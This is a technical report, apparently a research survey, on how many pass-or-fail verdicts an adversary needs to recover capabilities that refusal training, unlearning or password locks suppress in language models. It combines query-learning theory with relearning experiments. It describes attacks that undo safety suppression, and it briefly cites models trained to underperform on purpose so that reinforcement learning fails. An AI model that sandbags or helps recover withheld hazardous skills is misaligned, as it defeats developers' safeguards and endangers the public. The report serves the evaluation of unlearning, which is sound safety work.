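# How much verifier feedback lets an adversary recover a suppressed capability

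## Suppressed capabilities, verifiers and verdicts

A suppressed capability is a skill that a language model still has but that later training keeps out of its ordinary answers. The skill remains in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers often suppress skills deliberately. For example, a company may not want its chatbot to help anyone make a nerve agent, and training it to withhold the chemistry costs far less than building another chatbot without that knowledge. An adversary who wants to recover the skill needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones. Anything that does this is a verifier, and its reply about one proposed answer is a verdict. This report is about how many verdicts the adversary needs.

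Suppose a model can find whole-number solutions to difficult equations, but its developer trains it to do this badly, so that about two answers in a hundred are correct. An outsider who cannot solve the equations can still check a proposed solution by substituting the numbers and seeing whether the two sides are equal. This check shows whether an answer is right, but not what the right answer is or how close a wrong one came. The outsider can get one equation solved by giving it to the model repeatedly until an answer passes. Getting the model to solve new equations at the first attempt is harder and much more useful. A suppressed skill is recovered when the model shows it reliably on new prompts. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built similar models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password,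 and tried to restore the skill using a score of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.

### Suppression and removal

Greenblatt and colleagues also roughly distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the skill themselves. For example, a prompt may ask for the style of a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Their definition covers only what prompting can bring out. In this report, suppressed capabilities also include skills that only further training would bring out, provided the weights still support them.

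"Support" is hard to define because enough training can teach almost any model almost anything. The practical test is to compare the suppressed model with a similar model that never had the skill. If the suppressed model learns it much faster, some of the capability remained after suppression.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model relearns a suppressed capability faster than another model learns it for the first time. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean text, the model that had once known Korean learned it far faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to copy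 the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, so the copying cannot explain the speed. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the suppressed skills were multiplication and division.

Image classifiers allow a cleaner demonstration because they are small enough for researchers to retrain from scratch for comparison. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers "unlearn" a set of unusual aeroplane pictures, which cut accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Further training on only the pictures the classifiers were supposed to keep restored that accuracy to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never seen the unusual pictures stayed at 50% after the same training. Typical pictures showed no such contrast, because a classifier can get those right from its general knowledge of aeroplanes.

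Removing a capability means leaving nothing that gives the model a head start in learning it, for example by filtering the training data beforehand or training a fresh model on the outputs of a suppressed one. Verdicts then have much less existing behaviour to reinforce. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes amplifying rare but reachable behaviour from creating capabilities that need new information, tools or learning processes. Rewards can contribute to new capabilities too, according to the paper, but only alongside something like search or interaction that puts new behaviour within reach. An adversary trying to recover a suppressed skill mostly faces the easier problem of amplifying behaviour the model can already reach.

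### Causes that look alike

Refusal training is the most familiar cause of suppression. Developers reward a model for turning down certain requests, which, as Lee and colleagues point out, discourages the use of a capability but leaves it intact. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. Some methods train the model to do worse on the material it should forget, some push its predictions on that material towards uniform guessing, and some scramble its internal activity when it processes that material, all while trying to preserve performance elsewhere. Despite the name, many of these methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it. A developer can also lock a capability, for example with a password. Finally, a model may selectively underperform. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this so that reinforcement learning would fail to draw out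 a skill.

The other causes produce wrong answers, which, unlike refusals, don't show why the model failed. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested a model that scored 66.5% on four-choice biosecurity questions, along with two unlearned versions of it. Both versions scored about 30%, barely above guessing. The first gave a valid letter only 40% of the time and was right in about 40% of those cases, while the second gave a valid letter 90% of the time and was right in only about 30%. Adding unrelated filler text before the question raised the second version's score to 57.3% but produced no comparable gain in the first. Their original overall scores were not enough to tell the two versions apart, or to tell either from a model that had never learned any biology.

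An adversary who cannot see why a model fails at a task does not know in advance whether a given number of verdicts will recover a suppressed skill or be wasted on a model that lacks it.

### What the adversary can touch

An outsider with only chat access can send prompts and read replies. Verdicts then mainly help the outsider ask the same question many times and keep an answer that passes. This doesn't change the model, so the next question needs new verdicts. But the outsider can also use verdicts to compare prompts, and a prompt that works across new questions, as the filler text did, counts as recovery. Nothing guarantees that such a prompt exists or that anyone will find it.

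A fine-tuning service lets customers retrain a model whose weights the provider keeps. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The platform samples several answers per prompt, scores them and shifts the weights towards the high-scoring ones. Here verdicts change the model, but the provider keeps some oversight because the training data must first pass an automated screen. OpenAI stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start training jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft (2026), by contrast, announced in April that customers could train OpenAI's o4-mini this way from more than 13 regions.

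Full access means holding a copy of the weights. The holder can train by any method, for as long as the hardware allows, and no provider screens the data. The line between full access and fine-tuning services is blurry. Thinking Machines' Tinker, a service for training open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), lets users download the trained weights. It became generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

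In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the advantage of retraining a model over picking from its samples, using ordinary models that answered short factual questions. After training on right-or-wrong rewards, a model often did as well with one or two tries as it had previously done with 16 or 32. The gap nearly closed when both versions got 256 tries, so training had mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. An adversary with a verifier for every future question could therefore get much of the benefit of retraining by sampling many answers and picking one that passes. Adversaries need retraining if they will later face questions that nobody can check, or if each check is expensive.

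### Kinds of verifier

An answer key is a list of questions with their right answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes the usual set-up for mathematics. The model writes its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a simple rule checks it.

Executable tests check an answer by running it. A program passes or fails its tests, and whoever wrote the tests need not know how to write the program. The equation check from the opening example is also an executable test.

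A physical experiment tests a proposal directly, for example by making a compound and measuring it. The result can settle questions that no list or program can, but each experiment takes materials and time. Forecasting is a mild version in which events serve as the experiment, and once the outcomes are recorded, they can be used as an answer key. Thinking Machines describes how a team called Mantic trained a model on about 10,000 forecasting questions with known outcomes, rewarding probability estimates that matched what had happened. On questions the model had not seen, its score on a standard measure rose from 38.6 to 45.8.

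Judges are people or models that read and evaluate answers. They can assess almost anything, but they can be wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that its developers avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because a model in large-scale training tends to find wrong answers that the judge rates highly. Yang and colleagues used a model as judge, and on a sample of 200 answers it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time and accepted none that the humans had rejected. Its task was easier, though, because it only had to decide whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer.

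An adversary's access to a model can limit their choice of verifier. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists two main graders for OpenAI's service: another OpenAI model, or Python code in a sandbox with no internet connection. Code in that sandbox can run a test suite but can't receive results from a laboratory.

Unlike the other verifiers, an answer key already contains the answers it checks, so an attacker who has one gains nothing by getting a model to reproduce them. An experiment that counts those answers as recovered shows only that the model can learn a list. The attacker gains when the model answers questions outside the key or supplies material the key leaves out, such as the working behind a final number.

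Yang and colleagues found such gains when they trained models using verdicts on their answers to up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. They removed from the test set any question that asked about a fact in the training set. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, this training raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 30% to 46%. Training the same model directly on the correct answers left its accuracy at 29%. Verdicts therefore helped more than the answers themselves, at least for short facts and for models that failed to recall them without having been deliberately suppressed.

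### How the two training methods work

Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, which are prompts paired with correct answers. For each demonstration, often several times over, the training program measures the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of the correct answer and adjusts the weights to raise it. No verifier is involved, because somebody has already checked the answers. Good demonstrations are hard to improve on. On tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often restored most of a locked skill with just one. Verdicts matter when the adversary has no demonstrations, perhaps because only the model can do the task.

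In reinforcement learning from verdicts, the model generates its own training data. The model answers a problem, the verifier returns a verdict, and the training program makes accepted answers more likely. The simplest version, expert iteration, repeats supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best answers. In the form Greenblatt and colleagues used, each round uses 640 verdicts: the model answers 640 problems once each, the program trains it on the 64 best answers, and the improved model starts the next round.

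Expert iteration throws the failures away. Group-based training uses them. The model makes several tries at the same prompt, and the program compares each try with the group's average. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the standard formula for the score of try i, known as its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

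Here r_i is the reward, 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update. If one of eight tries succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If four of the eight succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a success is reinforced more strongly when successes are rare.

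If all eight tries fail, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal about which answers to prefer. The adversary has still used eight verdicts. OpenAI likewise warns customers in its guide that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve by this method.

### Notation

The central quantity is therefore the probability that the suppressed model, before any retraining, answers a given prompt correctly in one try. This probability is called the starting odds, written α. It varies from prompt to prompt, and an outsider can only estimate it by sampling. Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers per question, but a question with an α of 2.3% would still show no correct answer in 128 tries about one time in twenty.

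In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) model an answer as a sequence of N steps with k options at each, so there are k^N possible answers. They assume exactly one is right, so a blind guess is correct with probability 1/k^N. For a six-digit number, k is 10 and N is 6, which gives a blind guess one chance in a million. A suppressed model with α of 2% does 20,000 times better because its weights still reveal something about the answer. An outcome reward is a single verdict on the finished sequence, while a process reward is a verdict on each step, so checking every step of one answer uses N verdicts.

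Q is the total number of verdicts the adversary uses, for picking or retraining. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call these reward queries. The last symbol, δ, is the chance of failure the adversary will tolerate. Any claim about Q needs δ because even many tries can all fail. With α at 2%, a hundred independent tries at the same prompt all fail about 13% of the time.

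## What query-learning theory says about exact yes-or-no answers

Learning theorists have studied since the 1980s how many questions it takes to identify an unknown. The number depends heavily on which questions the learner may ask, even if the verifier never makes mistakes. Finding a hidden six-digit code takes 20 yes-or-no questions if any question is allowed, but up to 999,999 if each question can test only one code. An adversary who can only submit finished answers for a verifier to accept or reject is in the second situation, unless something else narrows the search.

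### Membership and equivalence queries

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) sets out the standard framework. A learner tries to identify an unknown set, knowing only that it is one of a given list of candidate sets. In one example, the unknown set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. A membership query asks whether a particular item is in the set, for example whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks. An equivalence query proposes a complete rule for the set and asks whether it is exactly right. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, which here is a pair of hands that the rule gets wrong. Angluin also defines "restricted" queries, which return only yes or no.

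An accept-or-reject verifier answers membership queries. The unknown set contains every correct prompt-answer pair, and each verdict shows whether one pair belongs to it. If a prompt has exactly one right answer, submitting an answer is also a restricted equivalence query about that prompt, because it proposes the whole solution. An equivalence query about the entire skill would be far more powerful, but somebody would have to certify that the model gets every prompt right.

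Angluin showed that random testing can replace such a certificate. A model that still fails on 5% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 random ones in a row. So an adversary who thinks the skill is back can check with about 59 verdicts. If the model fails a prompt, the adversary learns which one, but not the right answer.

### The counting bound

Suppose there are M equally likely possibilities and the learner asks Q yes-or-no questions. The replies form a sequence of Q yeses and noes, and there are 2^Q such sequences. The learner's final answer depends only on the sequence it received, so it can be right for at most 2^Q of the M possibilities. A learner that must always succeed therefore needs 2^Q to be at least M, which means:

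Q ≥ log₂ M

If the learner may fail with probability δ, the bound becomes log₂((1 − δ)M), so allowing a 50% chance of failure lowers it by only one question.

For a six-digit number, M is a million and log₂ M is 19.9, which gives the 20 questions. The learner reaches this minimum by halving the remaining range with each question, starting with whether the number is 500,000 or more. Angluin describes a general version called majority vote. The learner proposes the set of all elements that more than half of the remaining candidates contain, so any counterexample eliminates at least half of the candidates. With N candidates, about log₂ N equivalence queries are enough.

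Majority vote works only if the learner can propose any set, including sets that are not on the list of candidates, and can get counterexamples. An adversary with a verifier can do neither. For example, the adversary cannot submit "some number above 500,000" to a program that checks finished answers.

### Testing one candidate at a time

Angluin's simplest hard case is a single hidden string of n bits. Each query tests one string, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 queries to find the hidden one. For 20 bits that is 1,048,575 queries, while the counting bound is 20.

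Her proof uses an opponent who answers queries without having chosen a string in advance. The opponent answers "no" to every query, which rules out the guessed string. As long as at least two strings remain, each fits every answer so far, so the learner cannot know which is right. Each query rules out at most one string, so the learner needs at least 2^n − 1 queries to narrow the 2^n strings to one.

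The task remains hard even without a scheming opponent. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) considers a target drawn at random. A learner with Q verdicts succeeds only if the right answer is among the Q candidates it tried or is its final guess. If all M answers are equally likely, its chance of success is at most (Q + 1)/M. For a six-digit number, a thousand verdicts give at most about a 0.1% chance, and an even chance takes at least 499,999 verdicts.

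A hidden string has no structure to exploit, but Angluin found the same explosion in the number of queries for rules that have plenty. For example, a bank might approve a loan if the applicant has a salary and a deposit, or has a guarantor. Rules of this form list alternatives, each alternative lists conditions that must all hold, and no condition is a negative. Angluin gives an algorithm that learns a rule with m alternatives and v possible conditions from at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mv membership queries. With 21 alternatives and 40 conditions, the total is at most 862 queries. Without counterexamples, some rules of the same size require more than a million queries, even though the learner may still test any single case and any complete rule.

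An approximate answer is easy to learn but no use to an attacker, who wants the hidden string itself. Angluin notes that if the learner only has to classify random strings correctly most of the time, the number of labelled examples it needs grows in proportion to n. A wrong guess misclassifies only two strings, the guessed one and the hidden one, and strings too rare to appear among the examples barely affect the score. The learner can therefore score almost perfectly without ever finding the hidden string.

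### When a rejection contains the answer

If a rejection includes the right answer, the learner needs only one guess to find a six-digit number. Such a reply is a demonstration, which supervised fine-tuning can use directly. Software tests often provide demonstrations by accident when they print the expected output next to the wrong one.

If the learner proposes the wrong string in an equivalence query, the guess and the truth disagree about exactly two strings, the guessed one and the hidden one. Angluin's opponent always returns the guessed string as the counterexample, which tells the learner only that its guess was wrong. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a counterexample picked at random from the two would reveal the hidden string half the time. The learner would then make at most two wrong guesses on average, however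 long the string.

When a question has only two possible answers, a rejection also reveals the correct one. Anyone who can check answers to true-or-false questions can therefore find each answer with one check.

### The information in one verdict

The information in a verdict depends on how predictable it is. If a try succeeds with probability p, the average information in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

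*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. A verdict carries the most information, 1 bit, when half the tries succeed. It carries about 0.54 bits when one in eight succeeds and about 0.011 bits when one in a thousand does. At one in a thousand, around 88 verdicts carry as much information as one verdict when half the tries succeed.

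At those low odds, most of the information comes from the rare success. An acceptance carries about 10 bits and a rejection about 0.0014. For a blind guess at a six-digit number, the first verdict carries about 0.00002 bits on average, out of the 19.9 needed to identify the number.

A bit count can overstate or understate what an attacker gains from the verdicts. The formula measures the information the verdicts make available, but training may not extract all of it. Yueksel gave a small neural network information about an unknown through related tasks. Within a fixed training budget, the network used all of that information when the unknown had 5 dimensions and none of it when the unknown had 11. Yueksel also notes that an exact check can be worth more than the one bit it carries, because the learner can use an accepted answer immediately. An attacker who needs only one working answer can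 therefore succeed even if the rejections taught it little.

### Right or wrong, over many prompts

Recovery means answering new prompts correctly, so the theory has to cover rules that link prompts to answers. In the usual set-up, prompts arrive one at a time and the learner answers each with one of k possible labels. Some rule from a known class gives the right label for every prompt. With full information, the learner sees the right label after each prompt. With bandit feedback, it learns only whether its own choice was right, so a rejection rules out only that label. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) identifies this with learning from a "complementary label". Theorists count the learner's mistakes in the worst case.

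With full information, that number is the Littlestone dimension, L. It is based on trees in which every junction is a prompt with two branches, each marked with a different answer. L is the number of levels in the tallest complete tree where every path from the root to a tip matches some rule in the class. An opponent who knows the learner's method can force L mistakes by walking down this tree and always taking a branch the learner did not predict.

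*Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) extends this idea from two labels to any number and gives an algorithm that never makes more than L mistakes. For each possible answer, the algorithm computes the Littlestone dimension of the remaining rules that would give that answer. It then predicts the answer with the highest dimension. At most one answer can leave the dimension unchanged, so every mistake lowers it by at least one.

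For bandit feedback, Daniely and colleagues defined the Bandit Littlestone dimension, BL. Each junction now has k branches, one per answer, and a path represents a series of rejected answers. The tree qualifies if, for every path, some rule avoids all the answers rejected along it. The matching algorithm gives the answer whose rejection would leave the smallest dimension. Rejecting that answer always lowers the dimension, so the algorithm makes at most BL mistakes, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. Both algorithms show what the best possible learner could do, but nobody could run either on a language model, because that would mean keeping track of every rule the model might represent.

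The ratio of BL to L measures how much worse a learner does with bandit feedback. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that it is at most 4k ln k for every class of rules. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, explain that a factor of order k log k is unavoidable for some classes if the learner never randomises. They proved that the factor is at most of order k if the learner does randomise. Braverman and colleagues found a similar gap for learners that submit whole models and are shown one failure at a time. If the choice of counterexample treats the submitted model and the truth alike, learning takes on the order of L rounds when the learner sees the failed prompt with its right label, and up to the order of L·k·log k rounds when it sees only the prompt.

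Daniely and colleagues also describe a method that closely resembles expert iteration. The learner guesses a label at random for each prompt and trains only on the guesses that the verifier accepts. With k possible labels, a random guess is right with probability 1/k, so the method needs roughly 3k times as many prompts as learning from the correct labels. A learner that guesses better than chance would need fewer.

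### Two small cases

A learner answering three unrelated multiple-choice questions with four options each makes at most one mistake per question if it is shown the right answer after each guess, so L is 3. If it is told only whether each guess is right, it may make three mistakes per question before one option is left, so BL is 9. The ratio of BL to L is k − 1, where k is the number of options, and Daniely and Halbertal give this ratio for any case where the prompts are unrelated.

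A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. One correctly decoded letter reveals the shift, so L is 1. With only verdicts, each rejection rules out one of the 26 possible shifts, so BL is 25. The increase from L to BL is larger than for the quiz, but the learner incurs it only once and can then decode a text of any length.

How much feedback an adversary needs depends heavily on how the skill is suppressed. If a single learned habit keeps the skill out of the model's answers, as in a password-locked model, verdicts on a few prompts could plausibly restore it on all the others. If unlearning has damaged thousands of separate facts, a verdict on one may do little to recover the others. Query-learning theory cannot determine which case applies to a given model, so that requires experiments.

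### When the label is a whole answer

For an answer of N steps with k options each, the learner faces k^N labels. Raman, Raman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* that the number of possible answers to any one prompt is at most BL + 1. If every sequence is possible, BL is therefore at least k^N − 1. This lower bound is again 999,999 for a six-digit number, and about 10^47 for ten tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) from a vocabulary of 50,000.

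Raman and colleagues also showed that if the number of possible answers per prompt is unlimited, no algorithm can reliably learn from right-or-wrong feedback, even where seeing a single right answer would be enough to learn everything.

The table compares the cases so far, for a learner that does not randomise and has the worst possible luck.

| Task | Rejections, if each comes with the right answer | Rejections, if the learner gets only verdicts | Yes-or-no replies required by the counting bound |
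|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated true-or-false questions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three unrelated four-option questions | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Shift cipher with 26 letters | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| One six-digit number | 1 | 999,999 | 20 |

Real tasks are often easier than the case in the last row. Only answers that are still possible count towards Raman and colleagues' bound, so prior knowledge that narrows the field to 100 candidates lowers the bound from 999,999 to 99. Many tasks also have more than one right answer, as when different programs pass the same tests. If one in a thousand candidates would pass, random guessing takes about a thousand tries, however many candidates there are. A verifier that can judge each step separately can also remove the need for exponentially many guesses.

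### Producing something new

An attacker may only need to produce new valid outputs, without identifying a rule or finding one particular answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a model of this task in 2024, called language generation in the limit. A "language" here is any set of strings. The learner sees valid strings one at a time from an unknown language in a known collection. It must eventually produce only new valid strings, but it doesn't have to identify the language.

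*On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, November 2026) examines how many examples the learner needs and how far feedback reduces that number. The learner can ask a limited number of membership queries, which are the same as verdicts. Each query can eliminate at least one language, because the learner can pick two remaining languages and ask about a string that belongs to only one of them.

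Eliminating even a few languages can greatly reduce the number of examples guaranteed to be enough, because that number grows exponentially with the size of the collection. One of the classes analysed consists of languages that a simple machine can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. For ten such languages over a two-letter alphabet, with five states per machine, 2^41 examples (about 2.2 trillion) are always enough. Five queries reduce this to 2^21 (about 2.1 million). Both figures are upper limits, and the learner may need far fewer.

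The saving isn't guaranteed. Butoi and Cotterell construct a collection of n languages in which no query eliminates more than one, whereas ideally each query would halve the collection. The learner needs more than 2^n examples for this collection unless it can make at least n − 1 queries, which leave only one language and make examples unnecessary. For context-free languages, a richer class that can describe nested brackets, no algorithm can compute how many examples are enough, with or without feedback.

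The result assumes that the collection of languages is finite, that it contains the target, that every language in it is infinite, that each string either belongs to a language or does not, and that the replies are truthful. Butoi and Cotterell think these assumptions are reasonable when a program checks outputs against a fixed format. They fit a suppressed capability less well. Nobody has a short list of the skills that might be suppressed in a model, and the learner in this setting also receives a stream of valid examples, while an adversary relying on verdicts has no such demonstrations.

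The bounds also count the examples needed before the learner never makes another mistake, a stricter standard than most attackers would set. Butoi and Cotterell cite a separate result that, for any finite collection of N languages, some learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes in total, which means at most three for ten languages. An attacker who can tolerate occasional failures may get what they need long before the guarantee applies.

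Yes-or-no answers mainly let a learner succeed sooner in this setting. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a finite number of queries never makes generation possible where it was otherwise impossible. Unlimited queries do make it possible for some collections of languages, according to *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026).

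### What worst-case theory leaves out

The exponential bounds describe a learner that starts with no information about which answers are likelier than others, whereas a suppressed model starts with some. Yueksel's limit on success accounts for this information. After Q verdicts, the chance of success is at most the total prior probability of the Q + 1 likeliest candidates. That total is tiny when all answers are equally likely, but a handful of verdicts may be enough if a few answers hold most of the probability.

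Yueksel also proved that, starting from equally likely answers, each well-placed bit of outside information halves the number of verdicts needed. A suppressed model's weights can supply many such bits. If the model starts with a 2% chance of producing the correct six-digit number, which is 20,000 times better than a blind guess, its weights supply about 14 of the 20 bits needed to identify that number. Sampling then takes 50 tries on average, whereas a blind search takes about half a million. The hidden-string bound is therefore a fair guide to how many verdicts an adversary needs when a model has lost a skill, but not when the model is only withholding it.

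## How the suppressed model's starting odds set the number of verdicts

If a verifier never makes mistakes, the cost of one right answer depends only on α, the suppressed model's starting odds on that prompt. The adversary samples an answer, submits it and repeats until one passes. Call the average number of verdicts E. The first try always uses one verdict, and with probability 1 − α it fails and leaves the adversary where they began. So E = 1 + (1 − α)E, which gives:

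E = 1/α

An unlucky adversary needs more than the average. The chance that Q independent tries all fail is (1 − α)^Q, which is at most e^(−αQ). This falls to δ when:

Q = ln(1/δ)/α

With starting odds α of 1/1000 and a chance of failure δ of 5%, the adversary needs about 3,000 verdicts to recover one answer to one prompt. Half of all such searches end within 693 verdicts. Cutting δ to 0.1% raises the requirement only to about 6,900, but it grows tenfold whenever α falls tenfold.

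When prompts differ in α, the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many verdicts are needed. Suppose nine prompts each have an α of 1/2 and a tenth has an α of 1/10,000. The nine easy prompts take about 18 verdicts in total, and the tenth takes about 10,000. An estimate based on the average accuracy, 45%, would be only two or three verdicts per prompt.

### From one answer to a recovered skill

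Searching leaves the model unchanged, so recovery usually requires training. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu worked out how many verdicts training takes in a simplified language model. Their "base model" is the model that training starts from, which here is the suppressed one.

The simplified model writes its answer one token at a time. For each candidate next token, it computes a list of numbers, called features, from the prompt, the answer so far and the candidate. A set of weights turns each list into a single score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. Training changes only the weights, not the features. In a real language model, the trainable weights would be the last layer, and the rest of the network would produce the features.

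Two assumptions make the problem solvable: each prompt has exactly one right response, and some setting of the weights scores the right next token above every wrong one by at least a margin γ whenever the answer so far is right. The proof limits the size of the features and of these weights, since otherwise multiplying all the scores would inflate the margin. When γ is small, right and wrong tokens have nearly the same features, so the weights need more careful adjustment.

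The training method resembles expert iteration in that it learns only from accepted answers. In the most economical version, the current model tries each prompt once. If it fails, the method draws more answers from a mix of the original model and blind guessing, until one passes or the tries reach a set limit. To bring the error on new prompts down to ε, the number of verdicts this takes is, apart from constants and logarithms:

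Q ≈ (1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

A learner that sees the right answers makes roughly 1/γ² mistakes while learning the task. A learner with only verdicts needs about as many corrections, but it has to search for each right answer, which takes 1/α verdicts. The 1/ε term in the formula comes from having to find the prompts the model still gets wrong. Once the model fails on only 5% of prompts, it takes about 20 prompts, with one verdict each, to find the next failure.

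With α = 1/1000, ε = 5% and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 102,000 verdicts. That is about 34 times as many as it takes to find a single answer with 95% confidence, but afterwards most new prompts need no verdicts. These numbers show proportions and are not a forecast, because the formula leaves out constants and the margin of a real suppressed model is unknown.

The number of verdicts needed also depends on how the adversary spreads them across prompts. If the learner gets only one try per prompt, the terms multiply and the total becomes 1/(αεγ²), or two million in the same example. Retrying a failed prompt until an answer passes therefore takes about one-twentieth as many verdicts.

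### The Likelihood Quantile and the base-model barrier

Real prompts differ in their starting odds α. An adversary who accepts an error of ε can give up on the hardest prompts, up to a share ε of the total, and the number of verdicts needed then depends on the hardest prompts that remain. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the starting odds at this cutoff the Likelihood Quantile, LQ(ε). Formally, it is the upper limit of the values α for which at most a share ε of prompts have starting odds of α or less. LQ(ε) replaces α in the formula for Q.

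Suppose a suppressed model has starting odds of 10% on 80% of prompts, 1% on another 15%, and one in a million on the last 5%. With γ at 0.1 and constants and logarithms again left out, the costs are:

| Error the adversary accepts | Likelihood Quantile | Verdicts per right answer (1/LQ) | Verdicts for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 10 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 11,000 |
| 2% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 100 million |

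Going from 10% error to 2% multiplies the cost by about 9,000. The model's average accuracy of 8% gives no hint of this.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved a matching lower bound, so a cleverer method can't avoid needing about this many verdicts in the worst case. For any level of the Likelihood Quantile up to one half, there are a base model and a set of features for which every learner needs at least about 1/(LQ(ε)γ²) outcome verdicts on some task. It also needs at least about 1/(εγ²) different prompts. The bound applies to learners that combine the base model's answer probabilities with verdicts on finished answers. It doesn't cover an adversary who has demonstrations, and many tasks will be easier than the worst one.

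When the model does no better than blind guessing, the number of verdicts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu demonstrated this base-model barrier on an artificial task with 128-token answers and 32 groups of prompts, four of which had starting odds of success below one in a trillion. After about four million verdicts, the groups with better odds had improved, but those four still had practically no chance of success, as expected when one success takes over a trillion tries on average.

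They also looked for the barrier in real models. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Chinese model, before and after its training for reasoning. Training raised the odds of a correct answer on many problems, but both versions failed all 64 tries on the hardest ones. That is weak evidence of a barrier, because a model with an α of 1% would still fail all 64 tries about half the time.

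### One lock or many

Treating the features as frozen is reasonable if suppression has left the model's knowledge intact and changed only how the model uses what it has computed. In that case, the right weights still exist, and training has to find them again. The assumption fits less well for unlearning methods that scramble the model's internal activity, because they alter the features too, and the margin may shrink or disappear.

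The formula also counts the verdicts needed for every correction as if the odds on hard prompts never improved. This overestimates the total if one shared mechanism hides every answer. Suppose one prompt has an α of 1/10 and 99 others have an α of 1/10,000. If 50 accepted answers to the easy prompt are enough to disable a shared mechanism, about 500 verdicts recover the answers to all 100 prompts. If each prompt has its own mechanism, finding just one right answer to each takes about 990,000 verdicts. The number of verdicts therefore depends on the easiest prompts when the mechanism is shared, and on the hardest when the mechanisms are separate. The four hopeless groups in the artificial task were close to the second case, because each group of prompts relied on largely separate weights.

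Some unlearned models behave as if a single switch controls all the forgotten answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. The model scored 29.9% on four-choice questions about the forgotten material. After training on just five samples from the material it was supposed to keep, it scored 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. Five unrelated samples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. But the samples were demonstrations rather than verdicts, so the experiment does not show how many verdicts would have the same effect.

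Feng and colleagues warn that such tests can also teach a model things it never knew. They trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors, although it could not have known the answers because it predated the questions. Presumably the questions had patterns that gave the answers away. Optimised prompts can also supply answers the model never knew, since a 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to spell out the answers to 55% of a 1,300-question test.

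This objection applies less to verdicts. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so a few hundred could not supply the answers to a thousand questions, although the model could still learn from them a shortcut that works on badly written questions.

An experiment in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) suggests when success on easy prompts will lead to success on hard ones. A small model had to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. It never found one, so ordinary reinforcement learning from verdicts failed. Three methods designed to handle rare success by crediting individual steps or encouraging varied answers also failed.

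Then they made half the training problems easier, with five branches of five nodes. The model learned these and then solved the hard networks, with no change to the training method. Other easy problems did not help. After practice on networks with two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the hard ones. After practice on paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it mastered the easy half of its training problems and none of the hard half.

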